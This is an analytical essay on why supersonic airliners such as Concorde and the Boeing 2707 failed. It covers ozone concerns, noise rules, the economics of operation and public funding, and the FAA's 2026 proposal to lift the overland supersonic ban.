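Johnston (1971) estimated how 500 SSTs might affect the ozone layer in *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, the long version of a paper he published in *Science*. He assumed that the engines would emit only about a third as much nitric oxide as General Electric had estimated, because existing jets emitted less than that estimate implied. Even so, he found that a concentration the MIT study had treated as negligible would halve the ozone overhead in the busiest flight corridors.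 He warned that the nitrogen oxides might turn into less harmful nitric acid faster than expected, that engines might improve, and that winds made the exact effect hard to calculate. Johnston, Prather and Watson (1991), in *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft*, give his estimate of the global loss as 13%, plus or minus 10 percentage points.

When Congress cut off the SST's funding in March 1971, its members had heard about water vapour and skin cancer, but the government's own panel was dismissing the risk from nitrogen oxides. Johnston's warning reached the newspapers in May, just before the Senate voted on reviving the project. The Senate margin against the SST grew from 5 votes in March to 21 in May, but his warning probably explains little of the change. The Battle Creek Enquirer, a Michigan newspaper, found only one senator who admitted he would switch sides, Allen Ellender.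 He still favoured the SST, but he feared that a filibuster would delay money for federal salaries and disliked how the House had revived the project.

The argument Congress heard, that water vapour from the exhaust would damage the ozone layer, has held up badly. In calculations from 1989, the water vapour from a large fleet reduced ozone by only 0.09%. Opponents were right that nobody had shown the aircraft to be safe for the ozone layer, but their evidence in March 1971 concerned the wrong part of the exhaust.

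### How the ozone estimates changed

That autumn Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to investigate. In October 1972, while the work was under way, a National Academy of Sciences panel found Johnston's conclusions credible, according to Science News' *SST and the Ozone Layer* (1972). The department's Climatic Impact Assessment Program paid for stratospheric measurements, laboratory work and the first serious computer models. It concluded that nitrogen oxides from a large fleet would reduce ozone, and recommended engines that emitted one-sixtieth as much. In one MIT model, the Northern Hemisphere lost 16% of its ozone, according to Time's *Pre-Mortem on the SST*, which also reported that most aviation experts expected at least 500 SSTs by the end of the century.

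The estimates then moved up and down for years. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California repeatedly calculated the effect of the same quantity of nitrogen oxides, released at 20 km:

| Year of calculation | Change in total ozone |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 33% loss |
| 1975 | 10% loss |
| 1977 to mid-1980 | a gain |
| 1981 | about 5% loss |
| 1988 | about the same loss as at the end of the federal assessment |

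The assumed emissions stayed the same throughout, but chemists kept remeasuring the reactions. Nitrogen oxides help to make ozone below about 13 km, as they do in city smog, and destroy it higher up. Measurements in the late 1970s seemed to put the changeover above 20 km, but better ones in 1980 brought the estimate back down. In the years when models showed a gain in ozone, Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues at NASA calculated that 100 advanced SSTs would increase it by around a tenth of a per cent at most, and concluded that fleets of realistic size were no cause for concern. A ban on SSTs based on the 1975 figures would have looked overcautious by 1979 and sensible again by 1981.

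Nobody had to make that choice, because far too few Concordes flew to affect the ozone layer. Interest in larger fleets returned in the late 1980s. Johnston and colleagues report that one model predicted a global ozone loss of 19% with the engines of the time, and 2.8% with the cleaner ones manufacturers hoped to build. Altitude made at least as much difference. The same amount of nitrogen oxides removed 7.6% of the ozone when released at about 19.5 km, but only 0.7% at 16.5 km. However, the model divided the air into layers 3 km thick, which Johnston considered much too coarse for deciding where aircraft could safely fly. In its 1999 report on aviation, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) found that models still differed on how ozone below 25 km would respond.

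### Concorde's fight to land in New York

In February 1971 the British Aircraft Corporation assured Chatham and Huddle that Concorde would comply with every existing noise regulation when it entered service. Its engineers spent millions on the problem, but found that effective silencers would increase fuel use and reduce range too much. The finished aircraft was much louder than the limits for new subsonic jets allowed, although those limits did not legally apply to it.

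In February 1976 the US transportation secretary, William Coleman, allowed British Airways and Air France to fly Concorde to the United States for a 16-month trial, with up to two flights a day to Dulles airport near Washington and four to Kennedy airport in New York. The federal government owned Dulles, and flights there began in May. Kennedy belonged to the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which faced angry residents and in March banned Concorde while it studied the plane's noise at other airports.

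The airlines sued, and in May 1977 a federal judge ruled that Coleman's decision overrode the ban. An appeals court reversed that ruling in June, holding that an airport's owner could set its own noise rules as long as they were reasonable and did not discriminate. The Port Authority then lost under that standard. It already limited other jets to 112 PNdB, which Concorde could meet with careful flying, but it had refused to apply this limit to Concorde and had spent more than a year without setting another. The courts ordered it to end the ban, the Supreme Court declined to step in that October, and flights to New York began on 22 November 1977.

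The dispute kept the two airlines off what became British Airways' only profitable Concorde route for about a year and a half. It cannot explain Concorde's poor sales, since most other airlines had already given up their options to buy it. The courts also let airports exclude a noisy aircraft, provided they used a fair general standard. In 1978 the FAA exempted the existing Concordes from its subsonic noise limits, but required any later supersonic airliner to meet the 1969 limits.

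### A design that could not catch up

As subsonic jets got quieter, regulators tightened the noise limits. NASA began its High-Speed Research programme in 1990 to develop the technology for an airliner that would carry 300 people at Mach 2.4. Early studies suggested that such an aircraft could meet the noise limits then in force, and that cleaner engines could deal with the ozone problem. But the noise suppressors, which slowed the exhaust by mixing in outside air, would have been as big as motorhomes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why We Don't Have an SST*.

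But airlines would not have flown the aircraft until well into the next century. In *Community noise technology needs*, Boeing argued that people near airports would compare its noise with that of whatever other aircraft were flying by then. Engine makers were making subsonic jets quieter by fitting ever larger fans, which did not suit a supersonic aircraft. NASA's engineers therefore had to match subsonic jets that were easier to make quieter than their own aircraft.

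By the late 1990s the programme's technology could not meet the limits that engineers expected for the aircraft's first years of service. It was also proving hard to match the running costs of ordinary airliners. Boeing had by then agreed to take over McDonnell Douglas, the more enthusiastic of the two manufacturers, and concluded that a supersonic airliner would have to be as quiet and as economical as the best subsonic one. NASA ended the programme in 1999, though Smithsonian magazine gives the year as 1998. More than twenty years later, NASA was helping the FAA work on noise standards for a new generation of supersonic airliners (Berton 2022).

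## Why could supersonic airliners not pay their way?

The weight that noise rules added to the Boeing 2707 mattered so much because a supersonic airliner can carry little besides itself and its fuel. Concorde weighed about 400,000 pounds at take-off, and half of that was fuel. Its payload, the passengers, bags and cargo that earn revenue, was only 25,000 pounds, or 6% of the total. On a Boeing 747, payload was about 20% of take-off weight.

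Because Concorde carried so little payload, small mistakes had large effects. If its structure became heavier by 1% of the aircraft's total weight and the payload was cut to compensate, the airline lost 16% of what it could sell. If the range had been 2% shorter, the aircraft could not have crossed the Atlantic.

*Concorde* (Owen, 2002) collects the memories of officials, engineers and pilots who met in 1998 to discuss the project. Nick Gardner, who had prepared the British government's cost estimates, recalled that when the aircraft got heavier it needed a bigger wheel, which no longer fitted inside the wing, so the designers added a bulge. The bulge caused drag, so the aircraft needed more fuel, which required a heavier structure and then a still bigger wheel. Engineers redesigned the whole aircraft at least twice, with more expensive materials and methods, and each Concorde ended up costing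 about four times as much to build as expected.

In 1967 Peter Champion of the British Aircraft Corporation studied how weight had grown on earlier projects and predicted that Concorde would reach 400,000 pounds, close to the 405,000 it did reach. People inside the company at first called his paper "dangerous nonsense", and the managing director told him to tear it up, though he later changed his mind.

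### The cost of a seat across the Atlantic

The economic case for supersonic airliners was that a faster aircraft can make more trips. In 1959 Robert Six, the president of Continental Airlines, told stockholders that a supersonic airliner would cost about two and a half times as much as a subsonic jet but do more than three times the work, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. This argument was reasonable when the competition was the Boeing 707, which had perhaps 140 seats. But in 1970 airlines began flying the 747, which had about 400. It flew at half Concorde's speed but still provided twice as many seat-miles per hour.

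Fuel shows the difference most clearly. By the figures in PBS's *Supersonic Dream*, Concorde burned 6,771 US gallons an hour and a 747-100 burned 3,638. British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde* gives the same rate for Concorde, in litres. A flight from London to New York took Concorde about 3.5 hours and the 747 about 6.7, so each aircraft burned roughly 24,000 gallons per trip. Divided among the seats, that is 237 gallons per seat on Concorde and 61 on the 747. (PBS assumes that Concorde flew at Mach 2 all the way, which would reduce its figure to 174, but a real flight also had to climb, accelerate and slow down.)

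Total running costs follow the same pattern. Travel Radar gives the 1972 cost of a "block hour", an hour of gate-to-gate time, as $3,800 for Concorde and $1,835 for a 707. Concorde was still being tested, so its figure must have been a forecast. People often say Concorde cost twice as much to run as a 747, usually without specifying whether they mean per hour or per trip. Judging by the fuel figures, they probably mean per hour, which would put the 747 at about $1,900. The table uses that figure and ignores time on the ground.

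| London to New York, one way, 1972 prices | Concorde | Boeing 707 | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $3,800 | $1,835 | $1,900 |
| Cost per trip | $13,300 | $12,300 | $12,800 |
| Seats | 100 | 140 | 400 |
| Cost per seat, per trip | $133 | $88 | $32 |
| Cost per seat, per mile | 3.9 cents | 2.6 cents | 0.9 cents |

On these figures, a Concorde seat cost one and a half times as much as a seat on the 707, the aircraft its designers had set out to beat, and four times as much as a seat on the 747. If Concorde in fact cost twice as much per trip as a 747, each seat cost eight times as much.

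The next table shows how the cost per passenger changes with the fuel price and the share of seats filled. It starts from 12 cents a gallon, roughly what American airlines paid before the oil crisis of late 1973, and holds all other costs at their 1972 level.

| Fuel price per gallon | Concorde, full | Concorde, 70% full | Concorde, half full | 747, full | 747, 70% full | 747, half full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
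| $0.12 | $133 | $190 | $266 | $32 | $46 | $64 |
| $0.36 | $190 | $271 | $380 | $47 | $67 | $93 |
| $1.00 | $342 | $488 | $683 | $86 | $122 | $171 |

More expensive fuel hardly changes the ratio between the two aircraft's costs per seat, because they burn about the same amount per trip. But it widens the gap from about $100 a seat to more than $250, and passengers weigh that gap against the three hours they save. Empty seats are just as damaging. At every fuel price in the table, a half-empty 747 costs less per passenger than a full Concorde.

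The comparison is somewhat unfair to Concorde, since most of those 400 seats were in economy class. A first-class seat takes up the room of two or three economy seats, so by the same calculation it might cost $64 to $96, which is much closer to Concorde's $133. Airlines could therefore hope to sell Concorde tickets to people who already flew first class, but not to enough of them to fill hundreds of aircraft.

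### Hundreds of forecast sales and 14 aircraft in service

In 1959 the British committee that first recommended a supersonic airliner expected a market for 150 to 500 aircraft. Gardner did not recall any economists on the committee. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that American forecasts started at 25 to 125 aircraft, then rose to 500 and eventually to more than 800, even though about a third of the trips in the original estimates were lost once Boeing accepted that it could not fly supersonically over land. According to a reader's letter to FlightGlobal, Sir George Edwards, chairman of the British Aircraft Corporation, said as late as December 1971 that airlines might need 1,500 Concordes and later versions by the end of the century.

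By 1967, sixteen airlines held 74 options on Concorde. These reserved places in the delivery queue without committing the airlines to buy, and airlines took them mainly in case a competitor got the aircraft first. Edwards himself called them "phoney orders". Boeing had 122 such reservations from 26 airlines for the 2707.

Concorde lost its most important customers before the oil crisis, which is usually blamed for the collapse of its market. Pan American and TWA gave up their options on 31 January 1973, about nine months before the Arab oil embargo, and American Airlines and Japan Airlines followed within days. Derek John, who ran Concorde's marketing at the time, mainly blamed delays. He had told airlines in 1970 to expect an aircraft certified for service in 1971 or 1972, and then had to keep moving the date. Concorde's range was also too short for routes such as Frankfurt to New York.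 The oil crisis made it even harder to win these airlines back.

John believed he could have sold 50 or 60 Concordes, though Gardner remembered airlines that would not have accepted one as a gift. Jock Lowe, a Concorde captain and manager at British Airways, estimated that an airline could pay at most £30 million to £35 million for each aircraft, and that each cost two or three times as much to build. Building more would have lowered the unit cost by an uncertain amount, but each extra sale would have added to the loss until that cost fell by more than half.

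British Airways bought five Concordes and Air France bought four. In 1979 the British and French governments gave the airlines the five unsold aircraft, which brought the number in service to 14.

### How British Airways came to report a profit

British Airways had planned to fly each Concorde for 7.5 hours a day but averaged 2.6. Few destinations would take it, and few of those had enough passengers who could afford it. Malaysia, whose waters lay on the way to Singapore, wanted more landing slots at Heathrow in return for letting Concorde through. The two airlines filled slightly under half their Concorde seats across all routes, but about 70% over the North Atlantic.

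Idle aircraft are expensive because the owner has to spread their price over fewer flights. British Airways paid £164 million for its first five Concordes and spread this over ten years in its accounts, at £16.4 million a year. If each aircraft flew 2.6 hours a day, the five could make about 1,360 Atlantic crossings a year, and the purchase price came to £121 per seat per crossing. At 7.5 hours a day, it would have been £42.

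British Airways lost £30.5 million on Concorde between January 1976 and March 1979, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1980). The government then let the airline write off the purchase price in exchange for 80% of any future surplus. Even with no aircraft to pay for, the airline initially made no surplus, running an operating deficit of about £2 million on Concorde in 1980–81 (Hansard, 1982).

In 1982 the airline's chairman, Sir John King, gave Concorde captain Brian Walpole two years to turn the losses into profits, which took two and a half. Walpole's team asked passengers what they thought their tickets had cost. Many did not know, presumably because their companies or assistants had paid, and most guessed too high. The airline raised fares to match the guesses, concentrated on New York and sold charter flights. By 2003, a return ticket across the Atlantic cost $10,000 to $12,000, according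 to AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?*.

John McEnery, the official in charge of Concorde from the late 1970s, thought that writing off the price had made this strategy possible. An airline normally has to fly an expensive aircraft as much as it can before a better one replaces it. British Airways did not have to recover the purchase price, and no rival aircraft was coming, so it could fly Concorde only when the plane was likely to be full.

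The profits therefore left out the cost of the aircraft and the far larger cost of developing it. By a minister's estimates in a parliamentary answer in Hansard, Concorde would have needed a surplus of £80 million over the five years to 1984 to cover the aircraft and spares under the airline's normal accounting rules. A surplus of £15 million would have left it £65 million short, and a surplus of £70 million would have left it £10 million short. The state had also gone without about £20 million in dividends by March 1978.

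Lowe objected when others at the 1998 meeting called the aircraft free. In 1984 British Airways paid £16.5 million to end the profit-sharing deal and took over the cost of the manufacturers' technical support, which the government had been paying. Support cost more than £10 million in the first year, and Lowe estimated that financing the purchase of the aircraft would have cost about the same. The airline did well to make money despite this expense, but an airline that bought a new Concorde would have had to pay for both support and the aircraft.

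Walpole made the larger claim that Concorde accounted for about a tenth of British Airways' value when the government sold the airline for nearly £1 billion, so taxpayers got back some £100 million. Even if he was right, that was far less than the roughly £880 million British taxpayers had spent on the programme, mostly years earlier, when the pound was worth much more.

### Who paid

Almost all the money for supersonic airliners came from governments. In November 1962 R. A. Butler, Britain's deputy prime minister, reported to the Cabinet that most of his committee thought the project "cannot stand on normal expectations of an economic return". The manufacturers were enthusiastic but wanted the government to pay Britain's whole share of the pre-production costs. BOAC, the state airline that later became part of British Airways, would have preferred to wait and buy whichever supersonic airliner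 turned out best, and agreed to take part only if the government covered its risk.

An official who was in the room remembered Butler telling his colleagues, "I think you will do it, and I think you will rue it." By his account, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settled the matter by refusing to let de Gaulle build the aircraft alone. Ministers had expected the manufacturers to pay for production, but gave up that hope in 1966. By the end of 1972, the government was lending the manufacturers up to £350 million. A speaker in the House of Lords understood that the French government covered 90% of Air France's losses on Concorde (Hansard (1981)).

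Kennedy tried to make American industry share the risk. The government would pay 75% of the development cost, up to $750 million, and the manufacturers would pay the rest. According to *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976), four of the companies told the FAA within two weeks that they probably could not take part on those terms. They argued that development would cost more than the relevant divisions were worth, and that many of their shareholders would not live to see a return. Two financiers whom Kennedy had asked for advice recommended that the government pay 90%. By the time Boeing won the contract, the companies had secured those terms, backdated to cover earlier work.

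At the time, Boeing was paying for the whole development of the 747. Critics in Congress asked why private investors would not also back the supersonic aircraft if it was so promising. Supporters could reply that the project was too big for any company, and that the country would gain jobs, exports and technology that Boeing could not charge for. The point about size is fair, but it does not explain why the companies resisted paying even a quarter of the cost.

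The airlines put up $58.5 million under contracts that ruled out any refund. After Congress ended the project, it refunded them anyway and voted Boeing and General Electric $85.3 million to cover their share of the costs. Supporters then looked for private money to continue the project but could not find enough. The public bore nearly the whole loss, although the government was supposed to recover its investment once Boeing had delivered 300 aircraft.

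Economists had advised against the American project from the start. The RAND Corporation in 1962 and the Stanford Research Institute in 1963 studied it for the FAA, and both found "no direct economic justification" for it. The economists who spoke out against it in 1970 included Milton Friedman, Paul Samuelson, Kenneth Arrow, Robert Solow and William Baumol. Friedman and Samuelson famously disagreed about how much a government should do, so their shared doubts were hard to dismiss as ideology.

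A better argument for Concorde is that the money had wider benefits. Jean Rech, a French engineer on the project, said that much of it had paid for research and for learning to build airliners with other countries, and that this helped Europe's aircraft industry recover. But Concorde also competed with other projects for money. M. J. Michell, a British official who worked on Concorde, thought it was one reason Britain pulled out of the Airbus programme in 1969. By the time Britain rejoined ten years later, France and Germany had built a subsonic airliner that airlines were buying.

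### The Concorde fallacy

People commit the sunk-cost fallacy, often called the Concorde fallacy, when they continue with a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. They cannot recover that money whatever they decide, so only future costs and benefits should count. Suppose a government has spent £800 million on an aircraft and needs another £200 million to finish it. It should stop if it expects £100 million from sales, but continue if it expects £300 million, even though the project as a whole would then lose £700 million.

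Britain's behaviour only partly fits the name. Britain had spent little when it tried to leave in 1964, and the damages it feared owing France, around £200 million, were a future cost and so a proper reason to hesitate. The fear may have been mistaken. Roy Jenkins, the minister who had to negotiate, later heard from senior people that France had been about to give in, and Michell gathered that France's lawyers had expected to lose.

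For the next ten years ministers reviewed the project every three to six months, mostly in the hope of finding a way out. Michell remembered a constant feeling that all would be well "if we could only just get over the next hump". This is a different mistake from the Concorde fallacy, because even a minister who ignores past spending can decide to continue at every review, and end up with a ruinous total, if officials keep underestimating the remaining cost. The original estimate of £150 million to £170 million for both countries together grew about tenfold. In 1973 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that the governments had committed themselves to the whole project in one step, with no points at which they could withdraw.

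By early 1974 the government's lawyers advised that the loss of the options and the jump in oil prices had changed the circumstances enough for Britain to leave the treaty safely. A committee of British and French officials had concluded that Concorde could not be commercially viable. In July Harold Wilson, who was prime minister again, met the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. According to Ken Binning, the British official then running the project, they took 15 minutes to agree to finish the 16 aircraft already under way and build no more.

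Past spending may have influenced them, but they had other reasons. Binning recalled that the two leaders talked of honour. Jobs mattered too. Tony Benn, the industry secretary, represented Bristol, where British workers assembled the aircraft. *Love That Bird*, in the London Review of Books, describes him asking the chief test pilot to take about fifty shop stewards for a flight. Governments may reasonably pay for honour and jobs, though they could probably have bought these jobs more cheaply.

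The same rule about past spending explains how Concorde could be a commercial failure and still make money for British Airways. Once the aircraft existed, their price didn't matter to whether the airline should keep flying them, and from the mid-1980s it was right to do so. Anyone considering building another had to count the full cost, and after 1974 neither government was willing to pay it.

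## Which cause was decisive, and why is the overland ban now being lifted?

Supersonic airliners cost too much to run, their sonic boom kept them off most land routes, and in the United States an organised campaign ended their public funding. Any one of these causes might explain the whole failure. We can tell them apart by looking at places and years in which one cause was present and another was missing.

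### Was the aircraft uneconomic anyway?

If cost was the main cause, supersonic airliners should have lost money even where nobody restricted them. No ban applied over the Atlantic, where Concorde filled about 70% of its seats. British Airways still made no profit on Concorde until the government had written off the price of the aircraft.

Airlines should also have lost interest before the ban, and Pan American and TWA did give up their options on Concorde in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued the rule. But the FAA had proposed the ban in April 1970, which weakens this evidence because airlines had had almost three years to take it into account.

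Boeing's behaviour is better evidence. The company had the most to gain from the 2707, but after the government tightened its noise requirement in late 1969, Boeing said it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production. The first Earth Day was still months away, and the project's opponents in the Senate were losing heavily. The Senate did not vote to stop funding the project until about a year later.

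The Soviet Union had neither a ban nor a protest movement. Aeroflot flew the Tu-144 over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata, but ended passenger service on the plane after about seven months. This supports the economic explanation only modestly, because the fatal accident of May 1978 could explain the withdrawal just as well.

Cost cannot be the whole explanation, because it did not stop Concorde. British ministers heard in 1962 that the aircraft was unlikely to make money, and they went ahead anyway. A private company will drop a project like that, but a government can keep it going for as long as it is willing to fund it. Poor economics made the manufacturers dependent on public money, but that does not explain why Congress refused to provide it when the British and French governments did not. Noise limits also caused some of the 2707's extra cost.

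### Did the boom destroy a market?

The ban was decisive only if overland routes would have turned a loss into a profit. About a third of the trips in the early American forecasts disappeared when Boeing accepted that it could not fly supersonically over land. Restoring them would have made the market about 50% larger.

A rough calculation suggests that this would not have saved Concorde. Each aircraft cost at least twice as much to build as an airline could afford to pay, so the manufacturers needed to halve the cost. By a traditional rule of thumb, the labour needed to build an aircraft falls by 20% each time total output doubles. Even if the whole cost fell that fast, it would take three doublings to bring it down to 51% (0.8³) of the original figure, so the manufacturers would have had to build 160 Concordes instead of 20. Derek John, who ran Concorde's marketing, believed he could have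 sold 50 or 60, and half as many again would be 75 to 90. The American forecasts were for a bigger aircraft and were not very reliable, but the overland routes would have had to triple John's market to reach 160. Even 160 sales would not have recovered the cost of development.

The argument is stronger for aircraft that nobody built. A small supersonic business jet would carry people who pay a great deal to save time, and many of its trips would be over land. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA's proposal to lift the ban, lists only four special authorisations to exceed Mach 1. The FAA gave the first in 2003, for the private spacecraft SpaceShipOne, and the others for a Gulfstream business jet, Boom's demonstrator and an uncrewed aircraft. The small number could mean that the ban frightened investors away, or that few of them were interested in the first place.

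### Did the opponents kill it by cutting off the money?

Organised opposition best explains how and when the American project ended. If it was decisive, a similar aircraft should have survived where opponents had no good opportunity to cut off funding, and Concorde did. Like the American 2707, Concorde was loud and unlikely to make money. But Britain and France had committed to the whole project at once, whereas the American project needed new money from Congress every year. If three senators had changed sides in March 1971, the Senate would have voted to restore the funds.

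But those funds were for prototypes. A different vote would have given the United States an aircraft to test, and Boeing would then have needed far more money to produce it for airlines. Congress would have considered that request after Harold Johnston's warning about the ozone layer, and perhaps during the oil crisis. The opponents probably hastened an end that was already likely. Nobody can be sure of this, because Concorde's history shows how long governments can continue with an aircraft they do not expect to be profitable.

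### The view that politics blocked a viable aircraft

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, blames regulation. "For too long, outdated rules held back our engineers and manufacturers," he said in the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). Blake Scholl, the head of Boom, instead blames the way governments ran the first projects, describing Concorde in Skift's *New York to London in 3 Hours?* as a Cold War prestige project that never put commercial success first. If he is right, Concorde's losses are weak evidence of what a private company could achieve.

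The best argument for this view is that the overland ban took away sales that might have paid for a successor to Concorde. Subsonic jets became cheaper to run over several generations because airlines kept buying them, which let manufacturers pay for the next design. Concorde never had a second generation, so comparing it with a 747 means comparing a first attempt with the product of long experience.

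This is a reasonable argument, but the ban still allowed supersonic flight over the oceans, and engineers did try again. When NASA ended its High-Speed Research programme in 1999, they were still struggling to match the running costs of ordinary airliners. The case against the ban is much stronger for small aircraft that would fly mostly over land, because the ban did prevent a first attempt at building them.

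The decisive cause therefore depends on the event. Opponents in Congress ended the 2707. Cost is the main reason no country ever had a large supersonic fleet, and it would probably have prevented one even without the ban. The sonic boom mattered mostly because it gave rise to the opposition movement and made a poor business worse.

### How Mach cutoff keeps the boom off the ground

If the ban was the main obstacle, removing it should bring supersonic airliners back. The US government is starting to remove it, which will partly test this. Its plan relies on a way of flying called Mach cutoff.

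Sound travels faster in warm air, and air is usually warmer near the ground. The lower part of a shock wave coming down from an aircraft therefore moves faster than the upper part, and the wave gradually bends upwards. In still air, it turns back at the height where the speed of sound equals the speed of the aircraft. For example, an aircraft flying at 700 miles per hour at 36,000 feet, where sound travels at 660, is at Mach 1.06, and its boom turns back at about 22,000 feet.

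The boom reaches the ground only if the aircraft flies faster than sound travels at ground level, which is about 760 miles per hour. Sound travels at about 660 miles per hour at cruising altitude, so the highest Mach number without a boom on the ground is 760/660, or about 1.15. Below that speed, people may still hear a low rumble, which NASA compared to background street noise. The limit changes with temperature, wind and the height of the land, so an airline would need good weather data for the whole route and a reliable way to keep the aircraft below the limit as it changes.

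Mach cutoff recovers only part of the time that Concorde saved. Ordinary airliners fly at 550 to 600 miles per hour. Over the 2,450 miles from New York to Los Angeles, an aircraft flying at 760 miles per hour would save about an hour, ignoring the climb and descent. At Concorde's 1,350 miles per hour, the saving would be almost two and a half hours.

Boom demonstrated Mach cutoff with its XB-1 aircraft on 10 February 2025, as NASA had done earlier in a research project. NASA is now testing a different solution with its experimental X-59, whose shape stops the separate shock waves from merging into one loud boom. A future airliner built this way might fly over land at well above Mach 1.15. The X-59 first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet, the conditions planned for its tests, according to *NASA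 X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions* (Ryan, 2026). NASA still has to fly it over communities to study how people react to the sound.

### From a speed limit to a pressure limit

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with a standard based on noise. Scholl told Skift that getting from the XB-1's flight to "regulatory approval" had taken 115 days, but the order only started the regulatory process. The FAA held eight meetings with manufacturers and trade associations that August and published its proposal on 2 July 2026.

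Under the proposal, a civil aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over the United States if its boom did not exceed 0.11 psf at the surface. The operator would first have to show the FAA, by measurement, modelling or another approved method, that it could stay within this limit. It would then no longer need permission for particular flights or areas. The limit is about a tenth of the typical boom at the start of the Oklahoma City test and about an eighteenth of the boom Boeing expected from the 2707 in cruise, and Concorde would still have had to slow down to meet it.

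The government is proposing to lift its ban on supersonic speed over land but keep its ban on booms. The FAA chose 0.11 psf as the level at which a boom has effectively disappeared, based on NASA's measurements of Mach cutoff flights and a 1980 study of faint Concorde booms that reached New England through the upper atmosphere. As Aerospace America points out, this limits pressure rather than human annoyance. The FAA concedes, as it did in 1973, that it lacks the data to set a tolerable level of boom, so an aircraft like the X-59 would also have to stay below 0.11 psf.

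The FAA says it is acting now because technology has improved. That is partly true, but the agency already thought in 1973 that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. Since then, a company has done this with its own aircraft and lobbied to lift the ban, and the administration wants American manufacturers to lead. New evidence about public tolerance cannot be the reason, because Trump ordered the ban lifted a year before the X-59 first broke the sound barrier.

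No one has shown that Mach cutoff will work every day on long routes. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that the FAA relies partly on statements from manufacturers, some of whom say only that it "may be possible". The proposal also leaves out the superbooms from acceleration and sharp turns. The FAA argues that these are brief and local and that careful flight planning can control them, but people who live where aircraft regularly accelerate might disagree.

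### What still stands in the way of airline service?

The public had until 17 August 2026 to comment, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). The old speed limit stays in force until the FAA issues a final rule. The agency also planned to propose take-off and landing noise limits later in 2026, and aims to finish both rules by mid-2027. It does not expect any manufacturer to apply for approval of a supersonic design with only the first rule in place. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, does not expect to finish a standard for quieter booms until 2031.

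The FAA does not know how large the market would be. It estimated that the change would save about $2.4 million in paperwork over five years, but said it could not predict the number of routes, the number of seats or seat prices.

Some airline executives are sceptical of supersonic travel for reasons that have little to do with the sonic boom. The head of Air France argues that it is too costly and complex to operate on a large scale. United Airlines agreed in 2021 to buy Boom Supersonic's planned airliner, Overture. Boom promised in *United Adding Supersonic Speeds with New Agreement to Buy Aircraft* that Overture would leave the factory in 2025, fly in 2026 and carry passengers by 2029. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, no longer expects it to carry passengers by then. "It's going to take longer," he said in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s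 Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

In November 2026 Boom ran the core of its engine for the first time. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) explains that the same core is meant for the Overture airliner, which should cruise at Mach 1.7, and for gas turbines that will power AI data centres. Boom plans to deliver the first turbines in mid-2027 and to build 50 a year by 2029, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026). Selling turbines may help pay for the airliner, but it may also turn out to be the better business.

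The test is incomplete, because the ban is still in force and its replacement would allow only modest speeds over land. But Boom also wants to fly from New York to London, a route the ban never covered, and it does not yet have a finished engine for that route. So far, the evidence fits the economic explanation better than the idea that the ban was holding back an otherwise ready aircraft.

### Six conditions that made supersonic airliners easy to stop

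Three projects are too few to prove that any condition was necessary to stop supersonic airliners. But for each condition that helped, we can ask whether the outcome would probably have changed without it.

Sonic booms shook people's houses, and people knew what had caused the shaking. Harm that people could feel and trace was necessary for the overland ban, and the FAA is now willing to lift the speed limit for aircraft whose booms do not reach the ground. Such harm contributed to the wider abandonment of supersonic airliners but was not necessary for it, since Concorde also failed commercially over the ocean, where few people heard it.

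**Dependence on a funder who could refuse** looks necessary for the American cancellation. Boeing would not pay for the 2707 itself, so a vote in Congress was enough to end the program. Britain felt bound by its treaty with France and kept paying for Concorde, which had much the same weaknesses. Boom has private investors and may soon have income from turbines, so Congress could not stop it by refusing funds.

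The availability of a good substitute also looks necessary to the abandonment of supersonic airliners. Passengers who gave up supersonic flight lost a few hours, but could still cross the Atlantic on a 747 at about a quarter of the cost per seat. If the only alternative had been a ship, many more people would have paid Concorde's fares, and politicians would have found it much harder to refuse funding.

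**Only a handful of companies could build a large supersonic airliner**, so a few decisions were enough to end their development. The small number of makers contributed to the abandonment but probably was not necessary for it, because the aircraft's losses would have discouraged other manufacturers too. It would have mattered much more if supersonic airliners had been profitable.

If an airline broke the overland ban, people below would hear the boom, so the ban was easy to enforce. However, this ease of detection played no part in the vote against the 2707 or in Concorde's retirement. The proposed pressure limit would be harder to check than a speed limit.

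Supporters of the 2707 warned that foreign manufacturers would take the market, but Concorde went into service with only two airlines, and the United States lost very little by staying out. Concorde's poor sales were not necessary for the 1971 vote, when nobody knew how few would sell, but they were probably necessary for the decision to last. If airlines had bought hundreds of Concordes, Congress would have come under heavy pressure to revive the American program.

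## What else has been given up, and for what reasons?

The United States lost little by giving up the Boeing 2707, so the decision may be a poor guide to technologies that people badly want. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for harder cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Dropping a product because it loses money does not count.

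Supersonic airliners mostly fail this test. Concorde's airlines retired it because it was losing money, and members of Congress had doubts about the 2707's cost as well as its noise. The FAA's overland ban comes closest to passing, because it protected people on the ground at the manufacturers' expense, but the FAA itself gave up nothing.

The 1971 vote could still count, because the definition depends on what people might have expected to gain. The government was forecasting sales of hundreds of aircraft, so a senator who believed the forecasts but voted no because of the noise was resisting a real temptation. There were probably few such senators, since prominent economists had spent the previous year attacking the forecasts.

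### Geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials

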